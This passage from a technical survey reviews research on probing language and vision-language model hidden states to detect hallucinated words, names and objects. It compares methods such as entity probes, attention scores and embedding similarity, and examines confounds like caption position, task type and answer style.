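4. A recurrent network reads the hidden states of these tokens in order and turns them into one vector. The detector then checks whether this vector is closer to those of factual or of hallucinated training examples.

To test the selection, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced it with other choices of tokens. The table shows the resulting AUROCs on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems:

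| Tokens used | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | GSM8K, Llama 2 | GSM8K, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.843 |
| Last token only | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| Chosen by output probability | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| Chosen by DeepLIFT | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.893 |

The selection improves on reading only the last token by 0.04 to 0.06 and on reading all tokens by 0.04 to 0.08. This is a cleaner comparison than the one for HARP. Choosing tokens by their output probability hardly helped, perhaps because an improbable word is often just unusual phrasing.

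LAFaCT starts its search for the wrong word at the last token, where a substitution may be hard to detect. If little of the word's effect reaches that token, the first classifier is unlikely to respond to it, and other words may receive higher attribution scores. The method did find a substitution in one example. Asked for a Boston baseball team known for raising awareness of the disease ALS, the model answered with the Red Sox instead of Boston College, and "Red Sox" received a high attribution score. Wang, Li and colleagues don't report how often the method finds swapped names in particular. On TriviaQA, where responses are only a few tokens long, their detector did no better for Llama 2 than one that reads the last token of the prompt (0.858 against 0.859).

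A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token position. Preiß describes an earlier detector by CH-Wang and colleagues that does this with an attention module over all tokens. It worked best when combined with ordinary probes on the last token, so the two methods probably detect partly different errors.

### Checking every name in a long answer

These detectors give one verdict for the whole response, which is of limited use for a page of biography with thirty correct details and two wrong ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, addresses this with a detector that rates each name, date, number and citation while the model is writing.

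To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers full of specific details. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked the details in each answer, looked them up on the web and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at every token and scored each marked phrase by its highest-scoring token. For a second version, the LoRA probe, they also trained a small set of extra weights inside the language model to adapt its hidden states to the task.

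On long factual answers, the AUROCs and the share of hallucinated phrases caught at a false-alarm rate of 10% were:

| Detector | AUROC, Llama 8B | Caught, Llama 8B | AUROC, Llama 70B | Caught, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

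The labels don't distinguish invented details from real ones used in the wrong context. Claude was instructed to accept a detail only if it exists and is correct in its context. An invented court case and a real case cited for the wrong ruling therefore get the same label. Invented names may be easier to detect because they are unfamiliar to the model, so the scores for real but misplaced names could be well below those in the table. The probes did about equally well on people, dates and organisations, but this doesn't show whether invented details are easier to detect, since each of these can be invented or misplaced. Looking up whether each wrong name exists would be a simple way to separate the two kinds of error.

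Some errors involve a whole phrase rather than a single name. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, but the election may never have happened. Claude often marked the whole phrase in these cases, which Obeso and colleagues acknowledge stretches the idea of an entity.

Claude's labelling also misses some substitutions. Obeso and colleagues had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 subtle errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude caught 729 of them, or 81%, and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It missed the other 175 because it never marked them as details to check, and it correctly labelled every inserted error it did mark. The main results probably also leave out unmarked errors. The evaluation covers only marked details, so a wrong date that Claude passes over doesn't count as a miss for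 the probe, and the probe's true share of errors caught could be lower than the table suggests.

Short trivia answers are easier to label, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short answers the training included. Obeso and colleagues generated and labelled 8,000 long answers for each of the two Llama models. Labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe on another. A probe on a Mistral model did nearly as well when trained on Llama 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

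### False alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 10% per name is high for a long answer. If an answer contains 20 names and two are wrong, the linear probe on Llama 70B would on average flag 1.3 of the wrong names and 1.8 of the 18 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be mistaken. If all 20 names were correct and the false alarms were independent, 88% of answers would get at least one warning.

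A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses many more wrong names. To limit warnings to 10% of fully correct answers with 20 names, the false-alarm rate per name would have to fall to about 0.5%. If the scores are roughly normal, a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 would then catch only about 17% of wrong names. Scores within one answer are probably correlated, which would make the trade-off somewhat better.

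Obeso and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a probe to make a model stop mid-answer and decline the question as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, a larger share of the answers it still gave were correct, but any worthwhile reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical. False alarms would do less harm if the probe only highlighted doubtful names for a reader to check, because the reader would lose a moment of attention instead of the whole answer.

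### Splitting an answer into claims

Shortening the text also brings the error closer to the token the probe reads. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to divide long answers into claims that each make sense alone. They fed each claim to a language model and trained a probe on the hidden states. The probe worked better on the last token of the claim than on the first or second-to-last.

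This turns one long answer into many short sentences like those in Vicidomini's tests, with any wrong name only a few tokens from the end. One biography, for example, stated that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a real body but the wrong one for him. The probe gave this claim a 48% chance of being true, so a 50% threshold would have barely caught it.

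Han and colleagues trained the probes on answers about a range of topics and tested them on biographies. The AUROC was 0.73 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.76 for one with 405 billion. These scores are lower than those for entity probes, but the two sets of results come from different questions, labels and units of text. It also isn't clear how much worse the probes perform when a claim is separated from the rest of the answer.

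A probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.77 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model, about the same as a probe on the large model's own states. Reading each claim takes little computation, and Han and colleagues estimate that the whole method needs up to 100 times less than methods that sample many answers. However, the method relies on GPT-4o-mini to preserve errors when rewriting. If GPT-4o-mini corrects or drops a wrong name, the probe can't detect the mistake.

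### Swapped terms in scientific answers

Long scientific explanations are a hard test for all of these methods because they contain many technical terms, any of which could be wrong. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, built a collection of such explanations from popular answers on Reddit's r/AskScience, most well over 100 words long. They used a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to introduce errors by replacing one term with another, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA", or by negating a statement. A classifier removed replacements that were only synonyms.

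Human annotators then kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, factually wrong and correctly marked. In the final batch, 57% of the replacements passed. The finished collection has 474 replacements and 527 negations. On a sample that three annotators each checked, pairs of them agreed 73% of the time.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues tested how well language models find the errors when asked directly. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, classified 71% of answers correctly as altered or unaltered, and GPT-4o managed 67%. Those figures combine both kinds of error. For locating the error, the results are separate:

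| Model | Negations located | Replacements located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 47% |

Replacements look harder to find than negations, but the two tasks aren't quite equal, because the model had to pick out the exact term for a replacement and only the right sentence for a negation. Even so, about 61% of the wrong guesses pointed to words that had nothing to do with the error, often another prominent scientific term. Newer models may do better.

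These results also show the limits of asking a model which token to read. Extraction worked well for Orgad and colleagues because each question asked for one thing, and the model only had to find the part of the response that answered it. A question about how DNA replicates doesn't single out a term to check. A probe placed wherever GPT-4o suspects an error would miss the swapped term more than half the time. The alternative is to score every term and accept more false alarms.

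The models gave these judgements in their written output, so the results don't measure what a probe could detect in the hidden states. The collection is well suited to testing this because each altered answer has an unaltered partner and the position of the change is known. One could train probes at the swapped term, at the end of its sentence and at the end of the answer, and measure how quickly detection declines over the identical text after the swap. The test would need a control for surprise, because Gemma chose the replacements and another model might assign some of them very low probability. Replacing the same terms with equally improbable synonyms would show whether a probe responds to the error or only to an unexpected word.

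## Wrong details when the model has an image or a document

A model that captions a photograph or summarises a report has the relevant facts in its input. A probe can therefore catch a wrong word even if the model never learned the fact in training, as long as the model internally compares the word with the source. Detectors often score well on these tasks, but some score almost as well after researchers remove the image or document. Much of those detectors' success therefore can't come from such a comparison.

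### Probing an object's name

The typical error in image captions is naming an object that isn't there. For example, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, may mention a microwave when describing a kitchen that doesn't have one. Researchers usually find these errors with CHAIR, a method that matches words in the caption against a list of the objects annotators marked in the image.

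Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of each object's name. In all four models they tried, it worked best about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, much like Vicidomini's probes on text. The training needed no labels. Wang and Lai ranked object names by four signs of a hallucination:

- The state barely changes when a plain grey image replaces the real one.
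- The state is unlike those for objects in other images.
- Visual information has faded since the start of the caption.
- The model was unsure which word to write.

They labelled the most suspicious 12.5% of names as hallucinated and the least suspicious half as real, then trained the probe on these names. They repeated the process with the probe's own scores added to the ranking. The final probe scored 90% to 94% as high as one trained on human labels.

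A simpler method is to ask the model. Wang and Lai showed it only the image, asked whether the object was there, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The AUROCs on two sets of annotated images, COCO and AMBER, were:

| Model and images | Probe | Asking the model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
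| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Asking the model whether an object is present works better than probing, and adding the probe raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The probe is most useful when the model repeats its mistake, as these two models did by answering "yes" for 38% to 56% of the objects they had hallucinated. On development data from four models, the probe placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinated objects that the model confirmed among the riskiest 35% of names, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that it confirmed.

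Wang and Lai used the scores to block about 20% of object names while LLaVA wrote captions for 500 COCO images. Asking alone cut the number of hallucinated objects from 422 to 204. Adding the probe cut it further to 177 and removed fewer real objects (50 instead of 76).

In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) read the state one token earlier, just before the model writes the object's name. Their small neural network misclassified more than 20% of a balanced test set. With a threshold that flagged 1% of real objects, it caught about 20% of hallucinated ones. About one in ten object words in MiniGPT-4's captions is a hallucination, so at this threshold 1,000 object words would produce about 20 correct warnings, 9 false alarms and 80 missed errors.

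This state is read before the answer, so it is the same whether the model goes on to write "cup" or "bowl". Wang and Lai use the state at the first token of the name, but even that state is the same for "baseball bat" and "baseball glove".

### Position in the caption

Models tend to hallucinate more objects towards the end of a caption. They may name large, obvious objects first and then move on to small ones that are harder to recognise, or guess at objects that usually appear alongside those already mentioned. A detector can therefore score well by flagging objects mentioned late.

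Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that position distorts a common signal, the amount of attention a model gives to the image. Across LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 COCO images, real objects receive more attention on average than hallucinated ones. But at most individual positions, hallucinated objects receive as much attention or more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which a simplified case with invented numbers can illustrate:

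| Objects | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share that comes early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention at both positions, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention to the image is weak.

Models also attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they repeat it, and they repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

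Their detector, HaloProbe, handles position and repetition separately from the model's internal signals, which here are attention weights and measures of output confidence. One classifier trains on data rebalanced so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at any given position and number of repetitions. Position alone then can't improve its estimate, *f*, of the probability that an object is real. A second classifier uses only position and repetition, on data with the natural proportions, and gives an estimate *g*. The combined probability is

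*p* = *fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)).

For example, if the internal signals give *f* = 0.3, an object mentioned early in a caption, where *g* might be 0.95, is still probably real (*p* = 0.89). An object mentioned later, where *g* might be 0.6, is probably a hallucination (*p* = 0.39). Position is a legitimate clue for making the best guess about an ordinary caption, but measuring what the internal signals contribute requires testing *f* by itself.

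Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared position with seven existing scores that need no training. They used captions of 5,000 COCO images by each of six models. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the caption | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
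| Position divided by caption length | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| Attention to the image | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.813 |
| Attention to the caption so far | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.812 |
| Similarity of hidden states to the image and prompt | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.795 |
| How well the image alone predicts the object | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.762 |
| Probability of the word | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.703 |

On average, neither attention score beats relative position by as much as 0.01. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, no internal score beats it at all.

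Chen and colleagues edited the captions to test whether the scores depend on position, since a high correlation doesn't prove that they do. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the preceding sentences, which moved the object earlier but also removed the content of those sentences. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with text that contained no information about the image, which removed the content but kept the object in roughly the same position. Deletion lowered the suspicion scores. By comparing the two versions, they attributed 93% of this drop to position for attention to the image, 98% for attention to the caption, 67% for the similarity score in the table, and about 20% for a simpler score that compares hidden states only with the image.

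Attention depends on position partly because of dilution: as the caption grows, more text competes with the image for the same total weight.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the image with a blank grey one but kept the original caption and labels. A score that relies on the image's content should no longer distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention scores distinguished them almost as well as before, whereas word probability fell to chance or below. Results for some other models were less clear.

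When Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious elements first, as someone using a visual aid might want, hallucinations appeared much earlier. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the performance of both attention scores fell nearly to chance, while the scores based on hidden states or on the image alone did better. The effect varied between models.

These experiments didn't include trained probes, but a trained probe could also learn position. One of Wang and Lai's four training signals, the fading of visual information, is likely to grow as the caption gets longer. Position probably doesn't account for all of their probe's performance. On COCO captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, their probe scored 0.92, against 0.74 for position in Chen and colleagues' test. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.83. The comparison is rough because the captions differ. Asking the model avoids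 the problem because the question leaves out the caption. Part of the small gain from adding the probe could therefore come from position.

A detector can't use a word's position to tell which caption in a minimal pair is wrong, because the swapped words, such as "cup" and "bowl", are in the same position. Results on ordinary captions may therefore overstate how well a detector would catch a swap.

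### Absent objects and similar ones

Most of the errors in these tests are mentions of objects that aren't in the image. Some may be swaps, such as calling a cup a bowl, but CHAIR gives these the same label as objects invented outright. It also misses some swaps. If a man holds a fork and a spoon lies on the table, CHAIR won't flag a caption that says he is holding the spoon, because the spoon is in the image. Asking the model whether the image contains a spoon wouldn't reveal this error either.

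CHAIR's word matching also introduces errors. Of the 440 hallucinations it counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's COCO captions, Wang and Lai classed 127 as miscounts, such as when it took the colour orange for the fruit or counted a dog in the phrase "no dog". The figures above for blocking object names exclude these miscounts. CHAIR also misses errors in the number of objects because it checks only their types. For example, LLaVA described bottles scattered around a table that held only one.

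An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives indirect evidence about swaps. They gave each model its own caption with a grey image and checked whether it still predicted the hallucinated object. If it did, the error probably came from expectations about language; if not, the error depended on the image. Confusing a cup with a bowl would usually depend on the image.

They measured detection with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, whose chance level equals the share of errors in the data. On errors that persisted without the image, every internal score in LLaVA-1.5-13B beat both word probability and entropy by at least 0.12. On errors that depended on the image, these two output scores matched the best internal score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. Internal scores may therefore lose most of their advantage on swaps between similar objects. A trained probe might do better,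 but if the model's visual processing has already encoded the cup as a bowl, its later states may contain no sign of a mismatch.

Blocking a wrong name can also lead the model to substitute another wrong name. In one of Wang and Lai's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B described a small black appliance as possibly a coffee maker or toaster. After the detector blocked "toaster", the model tried "oven" and "microwave" and finally wrote "blender", which wasn't on the list of names to check. The image contained neither a coffee maker nor a blender. Across 500 AMBER images, checking only listed objects raised the number of unlisted hallucinated objects from 153 to 210. A much larger list reduced the total number of hallucinated objects from 312 to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects.

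### Natural and constructed errors in documents

Models also make one-word errors when the correct text is in the prompt. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how to detect such errors, gives two examples from Llama 2. One news article forecast six to nine hurricanes, but the model's summary gave six to eleven. A passage about bowling explained that three strikes in a row are called a "turkey", but the model wrote that a turkey takes four.

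CH-Wang and colleagues collected more than 15,000 responses in three tasks: summarising news, holding a conversation based on a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. Some contained errors Llama 2 had made, and others contained constructed errors. Human annotators marked the smallest passages that would have to change for each response to match its source, but they agreed only moderately about which of Llama 2's responses contained an error.

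Probes worked well on the kind of data they were trained on. On two of the three tasks, the best probe had an F1 score above 0.90 for whole responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught). But probes trained on constructed errors did poorly on natural ones. The probes may have learned features that the editing process introduced, or the constructed and natural errors may have been of different kinds.

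How researchers construct an error determines which shortcuts a probe can use. For the news summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had edited the response, so its wording could contain a clue. In the other two tasks, they left the response alone and changed the source. For example, one response called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and they changed the source to call him one of the least well known. The response is an ordinary sentence that was correct before the change, so a probe can't identify the error from the response alone. But the altered source may look strange, and a probe could react to that.

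### Reading an answer with a second model

When a task includes a document, the hidden states can also come from a second model, often called an observer, that processes the source and the response together.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, placed a linear probe at the full stop of the response's final sentence. For two sets of news articles, a GPT-4.1 model wrote one sentence using only information from the article and another with an invented detail. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer model, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 on one set and 0.97 on the other. This shows that signs of an error can reach the full stop, even though the full stop is the same in both versions. But GPT-4.1 wrote a whole new sentence each time, so the two versions differed in more than one word.

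The observer did worse on ContraTales, a set of short stories that O'Neill and colleagues built to test logical contradictions. The first sentence of each story states a fact, for example that a man has been bald for ten years. The last sentence either fits this fact or contradicts it, for example by sending him for a haircut. The observer's F1 score was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. If half of the endings are contradictions, a detector that flags every story scores 0.67, so the smaller model's result is only modestly better.

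Training the 9-billion-parameter model further on 1,000 correct endings raised its score to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the increase to a sharper internal distinction between supported and unsupported statements. But if some of those endings were also in the test set, the model could also have learned to recognise them.

Other results suggest that the probe responds partly to whether text is new or repeated. When O'Neill and colleagues applied it to a million passages of unrelated text, repetitive passages scored lowest. They also added the probe direction to a smaller Gemma model as it wrote summaries. When they pushed strongly towards "hallucinated", 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and repetition stayed below 5%. When they pushed the other way, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% contained repetition.

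Novelty is a good guide to errors in the news data because GPT-4.1 was told to invent a detail that wasn't in the article. It is less useful for substitutions. If an article says that one company sued another and the summary swaps their names, every word of the summary may appear in the article.

*Grounding Probes* tests observers on natural errors. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six language models to tasks with a supplied source. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The probe uses the hidden state averaged over the response. After training on 15,090 responses, it scored AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers on 2,700 other responses.

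Asking the same observers whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73, the opposite of Wang and Lai's result for images. Their question named a single object, while the question in *Grounding Probes* covered a whole response. *Grounding Probes* also used one untuned prompt for all the observers, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Pooling the six models' responses somewhat inflates the scores, because the models made errors at very different rates. Only 9% of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported content, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's. Based on the six rates, a detector given only the name of the model that wrote each response would have an AUROC of 0.72. Scoring each model's responses separately removes this advantage, and the best probe still averaged 0.857, well above chance. Response length explains little of the probe's performance. Length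 alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881.

RAGTruth also distinguishes evident errors from subtle ones, which would be useful for studying small substitutions. But *Grounding Probes* reduces the annotations to one label per response, so a response with one wrong number counts the same as one with several invented sentences. The overall AUROC therefore can't show how well the probe detects subtle errors.

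### Taking the document away

If a probe compares a response with its source, it should fail when the source is removed, just as an image-based detector should fail when the image is blank. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and gives them to a model along with a question. They gave a model the answer alone, the question and answer, or the question, documents and answer, and extracted features from its internal states in each case.

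On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input reached an AUPRC of 0.97. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's gain over the baseline. For example, if half of the answers were wrong, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only probe would score about 0.88.

A probe can separate correct from incorrect answers without checking any facts, because the two may differ in style. A model asked to write a convincing wrong answer might use longer sentences, give more specific details or copy less wording from the document. The model being probed may also assign the wrong answer a low probability because of its training. In a stress test, Magata and Shimomura had Gemini-2.5-flash write wrong answers based on each question, document and correct answer. The answer alone then worked nearly as well as the full input. It was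 much less useful on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there are no documents. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers suggest that the probe relies on the natural wording of the answers, not on a simple leak elsewhere in the procedure.

The remaining 19.4% still shows that the full input gives the probe information that the answer alone doesn't. Some of that information may come from the question instead of the documents. But the 19.4% may also understate how much the probe uses the documents. A probe can get 80.6% of the signal from the answer alone, but one that also has the documents may use them even when the answer's style would have been enough. A score of 0.97 also leaves little room for the documents to add anything.

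A stricter test would pair each answer with two versions of a document that differ in one word, so that the answer is correct for one and wrong for the other. Every answer would then appear once with each label, and a probe that ignored the document would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. CH-Wang and colleagues' altered sources come close to this design. The altered version would have to be as plausible as the original, or the probe could learn to recognise altered documents rather than wrong answers.

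### Sentence embeddings

Some detectors use sentence embeddings instead of a language model's hidden states. A separate model turns each text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then flags a response if its vector is too far from those of the source documents. These detectors are likely to miss small substitutions, because changing one name usually leaves the topic and most of the meaning intact.

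Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a score that averages this distance with two related measures, one of which estimates whether the source implies the response. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of errors and measured how many correct responses it flagged:

| Data | Type of error | Errors caught | Correct responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers taken from other questions | 96% | 0% |
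| WikiBio | GPT-3's errors in biographies | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several language models | 95% | 88% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |

An answer to a different question is easy to detect, even when the topics are related. Yeats and colleagues found the same for irrelevant answers. The detector didn't work on RAGTruth or HaluEval. Sinha examined 30 examples from HaluEval and classed 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error. Stronger embedding models didn't improve detection on HaluEval.

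When Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini to judge HaluEval answers, it flagged only 7% of the correct ones but also caught only 67% of the errors, so the two methods aren't directly comparable at the thresholds in the table. Sinha estimates that if the embedding method's threshold were raised so that it also caught only about 67% of errors, it would still flag 78% of correct answers. This is worse than flagging answers at random, so on this dataset the score must also depend on some difference between the answers that is unrelated to errors.

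Sinha concludes that embeddings don't provide the signal needed to find these errors, but his experiments mainly show this for similarity scores. As with hidden states, two embeddings can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a small way that a trained classifier would find. *Grounding Probes* does much better on RAGTruth, but it uses a classifier trained on the states of a model that processed the source and response together. Training a classifier on Sinha's embeddings of the source and response would show how much of his detector's failure is due to the similarity score.

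## What probes have learned, tested by transfer and controls

A probe can rely on a feature that correlates with errors in one dataset but may not in others. Detectors that keep working after researchers remove the image or document are one example. To check for this problem, researchers test the probe on data unlike its training data (transfer) and measure how well a classifier does given only the suspected feature (a control).

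### What an average score can hide

The AUROC for a mixed set of errors is the average of the scores for each type, weighted by how common the type is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the errors in a test set are obvious ones, such as irrelevant answers, and that a probe detects these with an AUROC of 0.98. The other 10% are substitutions, on which the probe does no better than chance. Its overall score is

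0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93.

A second probe that does equally well on the obvious errors but reaches 0.80 on substitutions would score 0.96 overall. That is only slightly higher than the first probe's score, even though the first probe is useless for detecting substitutions.

A pooled score can even exceed the score on every part of the data. This happens with RAGTruth, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found. RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data (data-to-text). Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries, so a detector gains a lot just by recognising the task. As a control, Dubanowska and colleagues flagged every data-to-text response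 and nothing else:

| Detector | AUROC on all of RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Task type only | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 |

ReDeEP combines attention to the source with a measure of how much the feedforward networks change the model's state. Within single tasks, its token version scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries, and 0.40, worse than guessing, on data-to-text. Hidden-state probes can use the same shortcut of recognising the task. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token identified them perfectly.

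Linear probes found some signal within each task, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69, but it didn't carry over to new data. After training on RAGTruth, a linear probe scored 0.51 on another question-answering dataset, SQuAD, where ReDeEP scored 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. Transfer between RAGTruth's tasks was also close to chance. The between-task result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the settings came from the pooled data. With those settings, a probe trained on questions scored only 0.57 on other questions, so there was little signal to transfer.

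*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an even worse result for RAGTruth, where all 22 detection methods tested had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. Other researchers got almost 0.9 from averaged hidden states on the same collection, but they trained their probes on more than 15,000 responses, while *PARALLAX* used 400 for training and 100 for testing. With only 100 test responses, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so the test could easily miss a weak signal. The same supervised methods can work on freely written answers. SAPLMA, for example, reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains. It would be worth checking how well the domain alone predicts the errors there.

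### A direction that changes with the dataset

A control can rule out one shortcut, such as task type, but not the many others that nobody has thought of. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* examines the geometry of hidden states to address this problem. It measures the mean shift in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The mean shift is the average hidden state of hallucinated examples minus the average hidden state of factual ones.

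A hidden state's position along this one direction gives an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for the full linear probe and 0.920 for Fisher's discriminant adjusted for limited data.

The fall to chance after removing the mean shift is weak evidence that the signal is mostly linear, because it would happen on any dataset, including with a probe for the language of a text. Removing the shift gives the two classes the same average state in the training data. The gradient of the logistic-regression loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the sum of (*p* − *y*)*h* over the examples. If all the weights are zero, *p* equals the share of hallucinated examples, and this sum is proportional to the difference between the two averages, which is now zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and the probe gives every text the same score. The better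 evidence is that a small neural network's AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the linear probe's.

The study gives several reasons to think that the shift reflects hallucination rather than a superficial feature. Answer length alone scores at most 0.61, and correcting for length changes the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. With random labels, the probe performs at chance, and the shift appears in all three models. But a recognisable style in the wrong answers would also produce these last two results, since all the models processed the same texts.

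An intervention provides stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding to the mean shift made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, while removing it made the model more truthful. However, the shift also came from TruthfulQA, so if it partly encodes how that dataset's false answers sound, adding to it could also make the model prefer those answers.

The direction also differs between datasets. Their mean shifts have an average cosine of 0.12, which is nearly perpendicular, though random directions in a space this large would average only about 0.01. The study attributes the differences to different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of the context. As evidence, it reports a cosine of 0.85 between the mean shifts of two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. But the halves also share a format and a way of writing wrong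 answers, so a dataset-specific style would explain the result just as well.

A pilot experiment used the same dataset but changed who wrote the answers. On TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the mean shift from those answers to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477. The mean shifts for the two kinds of answer had a cosine of −0.095. Because the questions come from the same dataset, the type of hallucination is a less convincing explanation for this failure to transfer. The study therefore limits its conclusions to paired examples, in which the dataset supplies both the factual and the hallucinated text. Such pairs can differ in many words, so even a score of 0.952 is weak evidence that a probe can detect one-word substitutions.

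### Changing the wording but not the fact

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of wording in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve the meaning:

- They made one to five random character edits in each statement, or inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters.
- They rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*.
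- They translated the statements into French and Spanish with a translation model.

The researchers also negated statements and flipped their true/false labels to match. For each version, they calculated the model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Perplexity is high when the text is unlike what the model learned to predict.

On the original statements by Azaria and Mitchell, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for SAPLMA-style probes on four datasets, where a more negative number means a faster fall:

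| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

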